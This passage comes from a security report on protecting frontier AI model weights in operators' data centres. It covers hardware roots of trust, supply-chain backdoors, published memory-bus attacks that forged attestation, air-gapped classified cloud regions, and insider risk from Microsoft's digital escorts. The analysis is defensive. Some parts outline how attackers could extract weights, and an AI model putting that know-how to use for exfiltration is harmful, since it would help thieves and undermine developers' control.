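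The firmest promise about staff is in an undated OpenAI policy for partner countries, whose projects include Stargate UAE. In it, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. If the same rule applied at Abilene, OpenAI might have to approve every Oracle technician who handles a server with weights on it. Oracle would then have to give OpenAI a say in which technicians enter the data hall, and neither company has said that Oracle does this.

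An audit would be the easiest demand to meet in public. An auditor could confirm that two-person rules apply, that Oracle destroys old drives and that OpenAI alone holds the keys, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. A useful audit at Abilene would have to cover Crusoe as well as Oracle.

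## Security chips and in-house processors as a check on the hardware supply chain

If about 14 servers at Abilene need replacing every day, OpenAI can't send someone to inspect each new one. It has to rely on security chips inside the servers, which check the firmware at startup and report the result. Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own AI processors, so they depend less on outside companies. Both approaches help against tampered firmware and dishonest suppliers, but much less against chips altered in the factory or equipment that a technician attaches to a running server.

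### How a server proves what it is running

A root of trust works in five steps:

1. The factory gives each chip a secret key, either by permanently setting tiny fuses or by having the chip generate a random secret. The chip maker then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the server powers on, the chip first runs a small program that is part of its circuitry, so nobody can change it later. This program "measures" the next piece of code by computing a short fingerprint, which would differ if even one bit of the code did.
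3. Each piece of code measures the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the operating system. Many systems also stop if a measurement doesn't match an approved value.
4. The chip signs the measurements with its secret key. The signed report includes a random number that the lab has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The lab checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the measurements against its own list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

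Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD does this for protected virtual machines. A small separate processor on the chip starts before the main ones, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and signs the reports with a key that traces back to fuses set in the factory. Asad et al. stress that a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If someone put a backdoor in the software before the lab approved it, the report will accurately identify software that contains the backdoor.

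The process also fails if an attacker obtains the secret key or gets the chip to accept false code, and researchers have done both. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted the root secret from the first chips with this AMD technology, which made it possible to forge reports. Google researchers found a flaw that could have let an attacker load malicious microcode, the instructions that control a processor from within. AMD released a fix, and customers can confirm through attestation that it is installed. An attacker could also steal the key that a manufacturer uses to sign firmware for all its products, though RAND thinks only very well-resourced attackers could do so.

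### The operators' own security chips

According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a card in Amazon's Nitro servers called the Nitro Controller checks its own startup code and then the rest of the server's firmware, while a separate chip holds the main processors in reset until the check is complete. If the card's own code has changed, the server goes out of service. The separate chip also stops the main processors from rewriting firmware, which matters for bare-metal tenants such as Anthropic because they have no hypervisor to prevent it. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, states that there is no mechanism for anyone to log in to these servers or read a customer's memory, and that the security firm NCC Group affirmed Amazon's claims in a 2023 review of the design. In 2026 Amazon added software with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines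 on the same server cannot read each other's data, but this adds little for a tenant that does not share its servers.

Microsoft divides similar work among several components. The Cerberus chip sits between a processor and the storage that holds its firmware, and blocks unauthorized changes to that firmware. Azure Boost moves networking and storage tasks onto separate hardware, much as the Nitro cards do. The Azure Integrated HSM, a security module that Microsoft said it would install in every new server from 2025, keeps encryption keys out of the server's main memory, but a model's weights are far too large to fit inside it.

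Microsoft also worked with AMD, Google and Nvidia to develop Caliptra, an openly published root of trust that chip designers can build into their own processors. An attacker can replace a separate security chip on a circuit board or tap the wires leading to it, but tampering with a circuit inside the processor is much harder. Outsiders can check Caliptra's design for mistakes, which they can't do with Nitro's, but they still have to trust that the factory built the published design.

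Oracle discloses less about the root of trust that reinstalls its servers' firmware, and at Abilene the company depends on Nvidia for the security features of the chips that hold the weights. Google's position is more like Amazon's. Its Titan chip checks a server's firmware before the main processor starts, and Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs.

All these systems protect the operator from its suppliers better than they protect the tenant from the operator. Amazon's engineers write the Nitro firmware, and Amazon approves it. If a spy on that team got a harmful update signed, every server would accept it as genuine. Wilson describes how customers can verify the software on their rented machines, but not the Nitro firmware underneath. To reduce this risk, operators could publish the measurement of every firmware version in a permanent public log. A spy could then no longer give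 one tenant's servers a special version without leaving evidence.

### What an operator gains by designing the processor

An accelerator is a processor built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, Amazon's Trainium or Microsoft's Maia. An operator that designs its own accelerators, as Amazon does for Rainier, can audit the source code and add security features without persuading a supplier. It can also keep control of the firmware-signing key.

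RAND's examples of deliberate backdoors show why the choice of supplier matters. American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines, and weakened its products. An export version of a radio standard used by police forces had a backdoor from 1995 until the flaw was publicly disclosed in 2023. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a weakness because the product works as its maker intended.

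However, in-house design covers only the first stage of getting an accelerator into the data hall. The table follows a Trainium or Maia chip through the stages and compares the operator's position with an Nvidia customer's.

| Stage | Who does the work | Operator with its own design | Operator buying from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The operator or Nvidia, with outside design software and some ready-made circuits | Controls most of it | Relies on Nvidia |
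| Making the processor | TSMC in Taiwan, for most advanced chips | Can test the finished chips | Can test the finished chips |
| Making the memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Relies on the supplier | Relies on Nvidia and its supplier |
| Packaging and setting the secret key | TSMC or a specialist company | Can set the procedure and audit it | Relies on Nvidia |
| Assembling boards and servers | Contract manufacturers | Can inspect | Can inspect |
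| Delivery and spare parts | Freight companies and warehouses | Controls the route and can inspect | Controls the last part of the route and can inspect |

The hardest stage to check is manufacturing, which happens at a factory called a foundry. Someone there could in principle add a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. The usual way to compare a modern chip with its design is to remove the layers one at a time and photograph them, which destroys the chip. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all rely on TSMC to make their processors, so switching from Nvidia to an in-house chip doesn't reduce this risk.

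Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and the factory may also set the chip's secret keys at about this stage. If factory equipment writes the keys, an employee who copies them could later impersonate the chips. It is safer for each chip to generate its own secret and never output it, and a company that designs its own chip can require this.

Assembly brings in many more suppliers, because a server board has hundreds of smaller parts, including power regulators, network chips and the management controller. The operator can X-ray a board and compare it with a known good one. This works well for finding an added component but poorly for finding a substitute that looks like the original.

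### RAND's supplier limit and the draft's inspections

RAND's SL5 rule allows only in-house hardware or recommended suppliers, and Amazon and Microsoft meet the first option only if designing a chip counts as making it. If the chips must also be manufactured in-house, both companies would need someone with access to intelligence to vouch for TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers. In the later RAND report on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect that protecting against the most capable states could require compartmentalized supply chains, and that some measures might take government support and years of preparation.

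The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't set an equally strict limit. It asks organizations to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by risk, assess them continuously and buy from lists of qualified manufacturers. Contracts must also bind subcontractors to the security requirements. For an AI cluster, that could mean imposing terms on a supplier's supplier that has no dealings with the lab. Even Amazon may have little leverage over the few firms that make advanced memory.

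The US government has access to vetted chip makers through its Trusted Foundry program. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the program only when contracting for the government, and that it might suit only some components. A small root-of-trust chip would be a sensible candidate because, unlike an accelerator, it doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing.

Under the draft, organizations would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They would check that the host server can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would physically inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

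Sampling works better the more chips the attacker has altered. Suppose an attacker tampered with 50 of the 500,000 chips Amazon received, about three servers' worth. If Amazon inspected 1,000 chips at random, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of picking at least one of the 50. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to inspect about 29,000. If the attacker had instead changed the design itself, every chip would contain the flaw, and inspecting one would be enough to find it.

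Both calculations assume that inspection can detect a bad chip. A hidden circuit that is inactive during testing would pass all three of the draft's functional checks. Sampling is therefore a good defense against counterfeits, manufacturing faults and missing security features, but a weak one against a state that has altered a few chips and knows which building will receive them.

### What the draft requires of an accelerator

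Cloud servers normally have a general-purpose processor, called the host, that runs the operating system and gives the accelerator its work. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting them. It would restore access only after encrypting its results.

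Nvidia already has part of this. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, found that many earlier research designs left data in GPU memory unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a more complete system. The accelerator starts in a confidential state, its links to the host and other accelerators are encrypted, and session keys become available only after the lab has verified both the host and the accelerator.

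| Requirement in the draft | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|
| An identity of its own and attestation | Available |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Available in confidential mode |
| Memory that the host cannot read | Available, but depends on a protected area in the host processor |
| A check on all code it runs | Partly available; also depends on the host processor |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Outside Nvidia's commercial threat model |

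Nvidia can't secure a Blackwell system alone because the chip depends on the host processor. If someone breaks the protected area in an Intel or AMD processor, the weights are exposed even if the Nvidia chip works perfectly.

The draft also describes a subtler attack that current accelerators don't prevent. A compromised host could order a series of operations that are each permitted but together leak the weights. Checking each operation's signature doesn't help, because every signature is valid. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the firmware accept operations only in an approved order, or combining many small operations into a few larger programs that engineers have verified. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the order and doesn't require trusting the host processor. It shows the approach is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it on a cluster the size of Abilene.

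Newer hardware closes some of these gaps. In January 2026, Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across the host processors, the accelerators and the links between them. This implies that the Blackwell racks already installed at sites like Abilene lack some of these protections. Rubin doesn't need an Intel or AMD host because Nvidia makes both the host processors and the accelerators. But the lab still has to trust the host, so Rubin doesn't meet the draft's requirement for independence.

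Amazon says its ban on operator access extends to Trainium (AWSInsider, 2024). Wilson repeats the claim for AI accelerators in general but doesn't describe encrypted links between Trainium chips or any tamper protection inside them. Microsoft has published more about the security of its Cobalt 200 host processor, which encrypts memory by default, than about that of its Maia 200 accelerator. Either company may have undisclosed security features. The public evidence makes it only plausible that their accelerators match Blackwell's protections, although both companies are better placed than Oracle to add the missing ones.

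Work on protected hardware is further behind for training models than for serving them to customers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, lists joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to run finished models in protected hardware. According to the agenda, current work focuses mainly on this use, even though training involves model snapshots and methods that are just as sensitive.

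### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which create protected areas in the companies' server processors.

| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
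|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and a signing key from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

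Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work. TEE.fail is more relevant to AI clusters because it works on newer servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the price of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They used secondhand parts to build a version that an amateur in RAND's scheme could afford.

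In the most serious result for model weights, Chuang and colleagues faked a valid proof without breaking into a GPU. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the host's part and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. The combined proof passed, although the work was running without any protection. A lab that releases its decryption key to any machine with a valid proof could therefore give an attacker the weights, even if the attacker's machine is outside the operator's building.

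The underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, which lets an observer look for patterns. Intel's older technology for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that the server version could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't fix the processors already in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses against these attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

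Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel said that TEE.fail doesn't change its position, and it had given a similar answer on WireTap, according to SecurityWeek. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025), AMD said that it therefore planned no mitigations. AMD also declined to mitigate another physical attack reported by researchers at KU Leuven and other universities.

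The companies' position is partly fair, because they never promised to stop someone with tools and access to the motherboard. But which attacks they defend against is partly a commercial choice. In December 2025, AMD released protections against a different attack that also requires physical access, although it acknowledged in its security bulletin that the attack was outside the threat model. Asad and colleagues add that AMD's newer firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup and includes the result in the attestation report. A large enough customer might be able to get the companies to defend against more attacks.

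### When the attacker works for the operator

These attacks are unlikely to affect most cloud customers, because an intruder would have to get into a guarded building and find the right server among thousands. But the operator's technicians are already inside, and on a dedicated cluster nearly every server they open belongs to the same lab.

Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design treats the company running the hypervisor as a possible enemy but trusts it not to tamper physically with a running machine, even though that company usually owns the building too. This division reflects what the chip can enforce, but it fits how a company works less well, because a spy who can't read the weights with an administrator's access might have a colleague with a key to the data hall, or be promoted to a job that comes with one.

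The protection still helps against some of the staff. Someone who takes a server from the loading bay or removes a failed one from its rack has a switched-off machine, and AMD's design doesn't require the lab to trust that person. The danger comes from people who can work on a running server unsupervised. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes about three minutes but also requires control of the server's operating system. That requirement would stop most burglars, but it is less of an obstacle to an operator whose staff install operating systems as part of their job.

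An attacker may not need physical access. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 on an attack called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud operator read and change a protected AMD virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. The attack required only administrative control of the server and worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on what appears to be the same flaw, lists a risk to data integrity but not to confidentiality, so AMD seems to consider the flaw less severe than reported. Unlike the physical attacks, Fabricked is the kind of attack that confidential computing is supposed to prevent. AMD treats it as a fault to repair and has released or scheduled fixes for the affected processors.

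The defenses researchers have proposed are poorly suited to a dedicated cluster. Chuang and colleagues describe services that confirm a processor is in a secure cloud building rather than in an attacker's hands. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organization vouch for its own machines. Both ideas would stop a thief who runs a fake server at home. But if the threat is the operator's own technician, the machine is already in the right building, and the organization vouching for it is the technician's employer. In their poster, Chuang and colleagues advise users to "ensure they trust their cloud", but confidential computing was supposed to remove the need for that trust.

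A stricter version would help more. The lab could keep its own list of every processor in the cluster and release decryption keys only to those. A key stolen from another Intel server would then be useless. The lab could also remove a server from the list whenever someone opens its case, and restore it only after two people from different companies have inspected it. At Abilene's assumed failure rate of 5 percent, that would mean about 5,000 inspections a year, a modest amount of work for a site that cost tens of billions of dollars. This approach would depend on sensors that reliably detect when someone has opened a case and that technicians can't switch off.

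SL4 requires confidential computing that withstands physical attack. No operator can buy that today for a cluster of Nvidia chips, so the operators of Fairwater's Nvidia halls and of Abilene cannot meet this requirement. Amazon could build the protection into a future Trainium, but the server's host processor would need it too, unless the accelerator no longer depended on the host. Until then, operators have to rely on guards, cameras and rules against working alone. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* cites strict control of physical access at the perimeter and building entrances, which keeps strangers out but does not stop an authorized technician.

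Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work had begun in mid-2026, it would finish between the start of 2028 and the middle of 2030. Manufacturers would still have to build the result into an accelerator and deliver it in large numbers. Even the earliest finish would leave little time before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

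## Air-gapped cloud regions built for classified work

Governments have put commercial AI models on their secret networks without waiting for tamper-resistant chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run isolated cloud regions, each a group of data centers operated as one unit, for US agencies that handle Secret and Top Secret data. As far as is publicly known, these regions use much the same processors as commercial ones, so their security depends heavily on guarded buildings, cleared staff and the lack of an internet connection. They are the best evidence in the operators' favor, because the same companies already do much of what SL4 and SL5 call for in running them.

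### The regions

Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, under a CIA contract reportedly worth $600 million. AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017) describes it as essentially a copy of Amazon's public cloud in a highly secured "on-premises" environment, which normally means a site the customer controls. Amazon opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level. Its two GovCloud regions, for unclassified government work, are connected to the internet.

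Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds have their own data centers, a staff of US citizens and fiber separate from commercial Azure, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, a reseller's guide, adds that the Top Secret regions are at undisclosed US locations and that only cleared US citizens operate them.

Oracle discloses less about its classified regions. It is one of four companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which covers every classification level.

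"Air-gapped" has a looser meaning for these cloud regions than in SL5. Microsoft states that its Secret cloud connects directly to SIPRNet, the US military's network for Secret information, which has users at bases around the world. If SIPRNet counts as outside the isolated network, a model answering questions over it would have to stay within SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, enough to serve about 96 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. If SIPRNet counts as part of the isolated network, the limit applies only at SIPRNet's outer edge, but the weights are then on the same network as a very large number of users and machines.

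Isolation also complicates software updates. On classified networks, staff typically scan new software and check its signature, then carry it in on disks or send it through a one-way link. Cleared administrators then install it from inside. Moving data out is harder, so an engineer outside can't simply download the error logs to see why an update failed. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes its full update procedure.

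Amazon's first air-gapped region began as a copy of its public cloud, so the two probably still share a lot of code. An administrator's password stolen from the public cloud is of little use against a region that isn't connected to it. But a backdoor hidden in the shared code could reach the air-gapped region through a routine update.

### What accreditation certifies

Accreditation is an official's decision that a system is secure enough for a certain kind of data. The company documents its protections, assessors test them, and the official accepts whatever risk remains. The decision covers a particular system or building, so Amazon's accreditation for its Top Secret regions does not extend to New Carlisle.

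FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. The Pentagon has a separate scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 covers Secret data. At level 6, a defense agency grants the cloud company a provisional authorization, and each military customer then approves its own use. The Pentagon also uses "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a "semi-official term", for its most highly classified systems.

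Intelligence agencies follow their own directives. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 covers the approval of computer systems, and ICD 705 covers the rooms and buildings that hold them. The table uses the authorizations that AWS and Microsoft list for their regions.

| Scheme | What it covers | Examples | Relation to SL4 and SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for unclassified data | AWS GovCloud, Azure Government | SL4 requires equivalent controls but not the certificate |
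| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services for Secret data | AWS Secret, Azure Government Secret | Later versions of the draft SL5 standard will build on it |
| ICD 503 | Intelligence agencies' computer systems | AWS Secret, Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | Relevant to the Top Secret/SCI-equivalent protection that SL5 requires |
| ICD 705 | Secure rooms and buildings | Azure Government Top Secret | RAND cites it for SL5, and the draft adapts it |

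These schemes classify data by the harm its loss would cause, whereas RAND's levels describe the attackers a system can stop. The two are related because the most sensitive data attracts the most capable spies. But accreditation does not necessarily show that a system could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service.

Each scheme also covers only part of a RAND level. AWS GovCloud meets FedRAMP High, but RAND gives it as an example of a suitable network for SL3. SL4 also requires measures such as a hardware cap on outgoing data and four independent layers of security. Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI is only one of the 17 measures RAND adds at SL5.

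Thiergart and colleagues plan to map Impact Level 6, and the standards it is based on, to their SL5 requirements in later revisions. A cloud accredited for Secret data would therefore already have many of the necessary controls but would still need to add many more.

### Which models run there

Frontier models now reach classified networks much faster than they used to. DefenseScoop reported that Microsoft had placed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud by May 2024, but only for testing. The service that hosts OpenAI's models there was authorized in early 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), almost two years after GPT-4's public release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud about seven months after its release, when Amazon launched its model-hosting service there in January 2025 (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*).

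GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds only about five weeks after OpenAI released it in December 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) gives 15 January as the date it became available in both. The hosting service was already authorized by then, which probably explains much of the speedup.

Delays still happen, even on unclassified systems. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing.

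On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon had not said when the models would arrive and that some of the companies were still finalizing details.

Anthropic was not on the list. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. By September, about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Military users of Palantir's Maven system were using ChatGPT and Grok instead. Claude was still available for unclassified government work on Amazon's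 cloud in June, when AWS (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached GovCloud.

### Government capacity and a training campus

In November 2025, Amazon announced it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction starting in 2026. Amazon repeated the goal in mid-2026, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

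The total is comparable to the capacity of a frontier training campus. It exceeds the 1,037 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle today and is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects there in early 2028. But Amazon will divide it among Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions and has not published the shares. If it split the capacity equally among the six existing regions, each would get about 217 megawatts, a fifth of what New Carlisle has now, and the four classified regions together would have less than New Carlisle.

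Amazon's budget works out at about $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle imply almost the same figure, which suggests that secure construction adds little to the total cost, most of which is for chips. The comparison is rough because Amazon's figure is an upper limit, some of the money is for unclassified regions, and the two totals may not include the same things.

Amazon says government customers will be able to train and customize models in these regions. None of the three companies has announced that it trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region, so it is still unproven that an operator can run such a job behind an air gap.

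### Training behind an air gap

A classified region receives a finished model, which is easier for a secure site than sending one out. RAND's caps apply to outgoing data, so they don't restrict a two-terabyte file coming in. But a lab that trains behind an air gap has to bring a full copy out before it can sell the model online.

The copy of a model's weights in a classified region is also rarely the only one. OpenAI was already serving GPT-5.2 to the public when Microsoft put the model in its Top Secret cloud, so a thief who wanted the weights had little reason to attack the best-guarded copy. These regions exist mainly to protect the government's questions and documents, and the operators' long record is in protecting that kind of data. The weights benefit from the same protections but have not been the main target.

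The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has no access after deployment. Government lawyers initially argued that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude on national security systems, then abandoned the claim. Anthropic had denied having any kind of "kill switch" in an April filing, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government's version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic cannot see even those scores.

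A training cluster can't exclude its developer in this way. Researchers have to examine the model's outputs, change the code and restart failed runs, often several times a day. Under the draft SL5 standard, they could do this from secure offices on the same isolated network. They would also need a steady supply of outside software and data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks and human review. This would be slow for a lab that brings in large new datasets.

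Vincent quotes an unnamed US official who said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official was describing GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and blamed missing features such as AI agents, so the gap is a poor measure of how much an air gap slows work. A lab could build those features for its own network, but it would find it harder to replace the convenience of downloading new tools on demand.

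Security updates are more urgent than new models. From SL3 upward, RAND requires production systems to install critical updates within seven days. GPT-5.2's five weeks would be too slow for these updates, so an isolated cluster needs a faster way to import them. But every import could bring in malware, so an operator that patches more often has to inspect more deliveries.

The number of cleared workers may be the hardest input to increase. The US government normally clears only citizens whom an agency or cleared contractor has sponsored for classified work. Amazon has hired nearly 1,000 people at New Carlisle alone, and many researchers at US labs are not citizens. Companies need a clearance too. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the court order, while Amazon took less than a year from announcing Project Rainier to declaring it fully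 operational.

### Accidental connections

Even a well-run air gap sometimes fails. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside, to check that it can't. RAND requires the same kind of test at SL4. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

That is nearly one a day, but the figure comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether it covers a single network or several. The events were not necessarily break-ins. Someone might have plugged a cable into the wrong socket. Still, the count shows that experienced staff working under strict rules make mistakes that connect isolated networks to the outside.

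A brief connection may be long enough to lose an important document, but weights take longer to copy. At one gigabit per second, an hour's connection could carry 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of a two-terabyte file. The thief would also need malware already inside the network, which is realistic for a state. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware toolkits used over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks through USB drives, all suspected to be the work of state-linked groups.

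A second barrier inside the air gap, such as the draft SL5 standard's bandwidth limit on weight enclaves, would help a great deal. Suppose all 300 events happened on one network, each lasted an hour, and the enclave's connection could carry only 25 kilobits per second, SL4's suggested cap for a two-terabyte model. A thief who used every event would get about 3.4 gigabytes, less than 0.2 percent of the weights. The barrier fails only if someone makes the accidental connection inside the enclave.

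### From the CIA to a private lab

Supporters of the operators can reasonably argue that a company trusted with the CIA's secrets can be trusted with a lab's weights. The argument is strong on know-how. Amazon and Microsoft have run air-gapped regions for years, with separate staff and networks, and Microsoft has facilities accredited to the building standard on which the SL5 draft is based. The companies clearly know how to build these features, so if New Carlisle or Fairwater lacks them, the likely reasons are cost, speed and the need to serve customers.

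Classified regions are weaker evidence that a private cluster would be as secure, because the government provides part of their security. It investigates the staff, shares intelligence about foreign spies and can prosecute people who leak classified information. If Amazon's first Top Secret region was on government premises, the government may also have guarded the site. RAND's SL4 measures for people with direct access to the weights include help from counterintelligence agencies "if possible", and its SL5 measures include counterintelligence support for those who handle sensitive material. Intelligence agencies get this support routinely, but a private tenant has to ask for it and, without clearances, has to rely on its own vetting.

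Amazon has started to open its classified cloud to private companies. In mid-2026 it launched the AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, where cleared defense contractors and research institutions can run their own classified work. It has a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6 and cuts the time to set up a classified environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it.

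This is probably the closest thing for sale to what a lab would need, short of a purpose-built site like the one RAND designed in 2026. But it is for Secret data, a level below what SL5 requires, and Amazon designed it for classified workloads, while a commercial model's weights ordinarily aren't classified. A lab would probably need either a government program to sponsor the work or a decision to classify the weights. Classification would bring the government's protections but make it very difficult to sell the model to the public or let uncleared researchers work on it.

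A lab that depends on the government for vetting and counterintelligence could also lose both over a disagreement unrelated to how well it guards its weights. In August 2026, the California court ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic and had unlawfully designated the company a supply chain risk. A second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in September, and the Pentagon kept moving its classified work to other companies. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic's facility clearance when limits on military use of Claude were already in place, and it did not treat those limits as a security risk until it acted against the company.

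## Vetting of cloud staff and the risk of recruited insiders

Government cloud regions rely on cleared staff, but a clearance assesses a person's trustworthiness, not their technical skill. That difference mattered in Microsoft's work for the Pentagon, where for nearly a decade engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department systems by telling cleared Americans what to type. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025 in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025).

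### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Many of Microsoft's engineers work in India, China and the European Union, so the company hired "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, to act for them. An engineer abroad described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. Because the engineer never logged in, Microsoft could say that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, ProPublica reported.

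These systems held the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations, but they were separate from the air-gapped Secret and Top Secret regions.

The arrangement's safety depended on how well the escorts understood the commands. Some escorts were former military personnel who had little coding experience and were paid barely more than the minimum wage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escort would have no idea. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

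Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, argued that audit logs and other safeguards left little risk. Logs help investigators find out who ran a command, but they are less useful for protecting model weights, because a thief could copy the weights over a fast link before anyone reads the log.

ProPublica reported an opportunity for espionage but no known case of it. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said intelligence officers "would love to have had access like that". Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. An engineer who was honest when Microsoft hired them could therefore become a state-compromised insider later.

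Microsoft said it had described the escorts in documents submitted to the government, but the Pentagon's IT agency did not know about them until ProPublica asked. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Pentagon. It did not mention the company's operations in China or the foreign engineers who wrote the commands.

After the practice became public, Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using China-based engineers on Pentagon cloud systems, and ProPublica reported that the company was considering the same change for other government customers. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation and a third-party audit, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon banned vendors from using China-based personnel in September (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025). ProPublica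 reported that the new rules limit vendors to staff from non-adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified.

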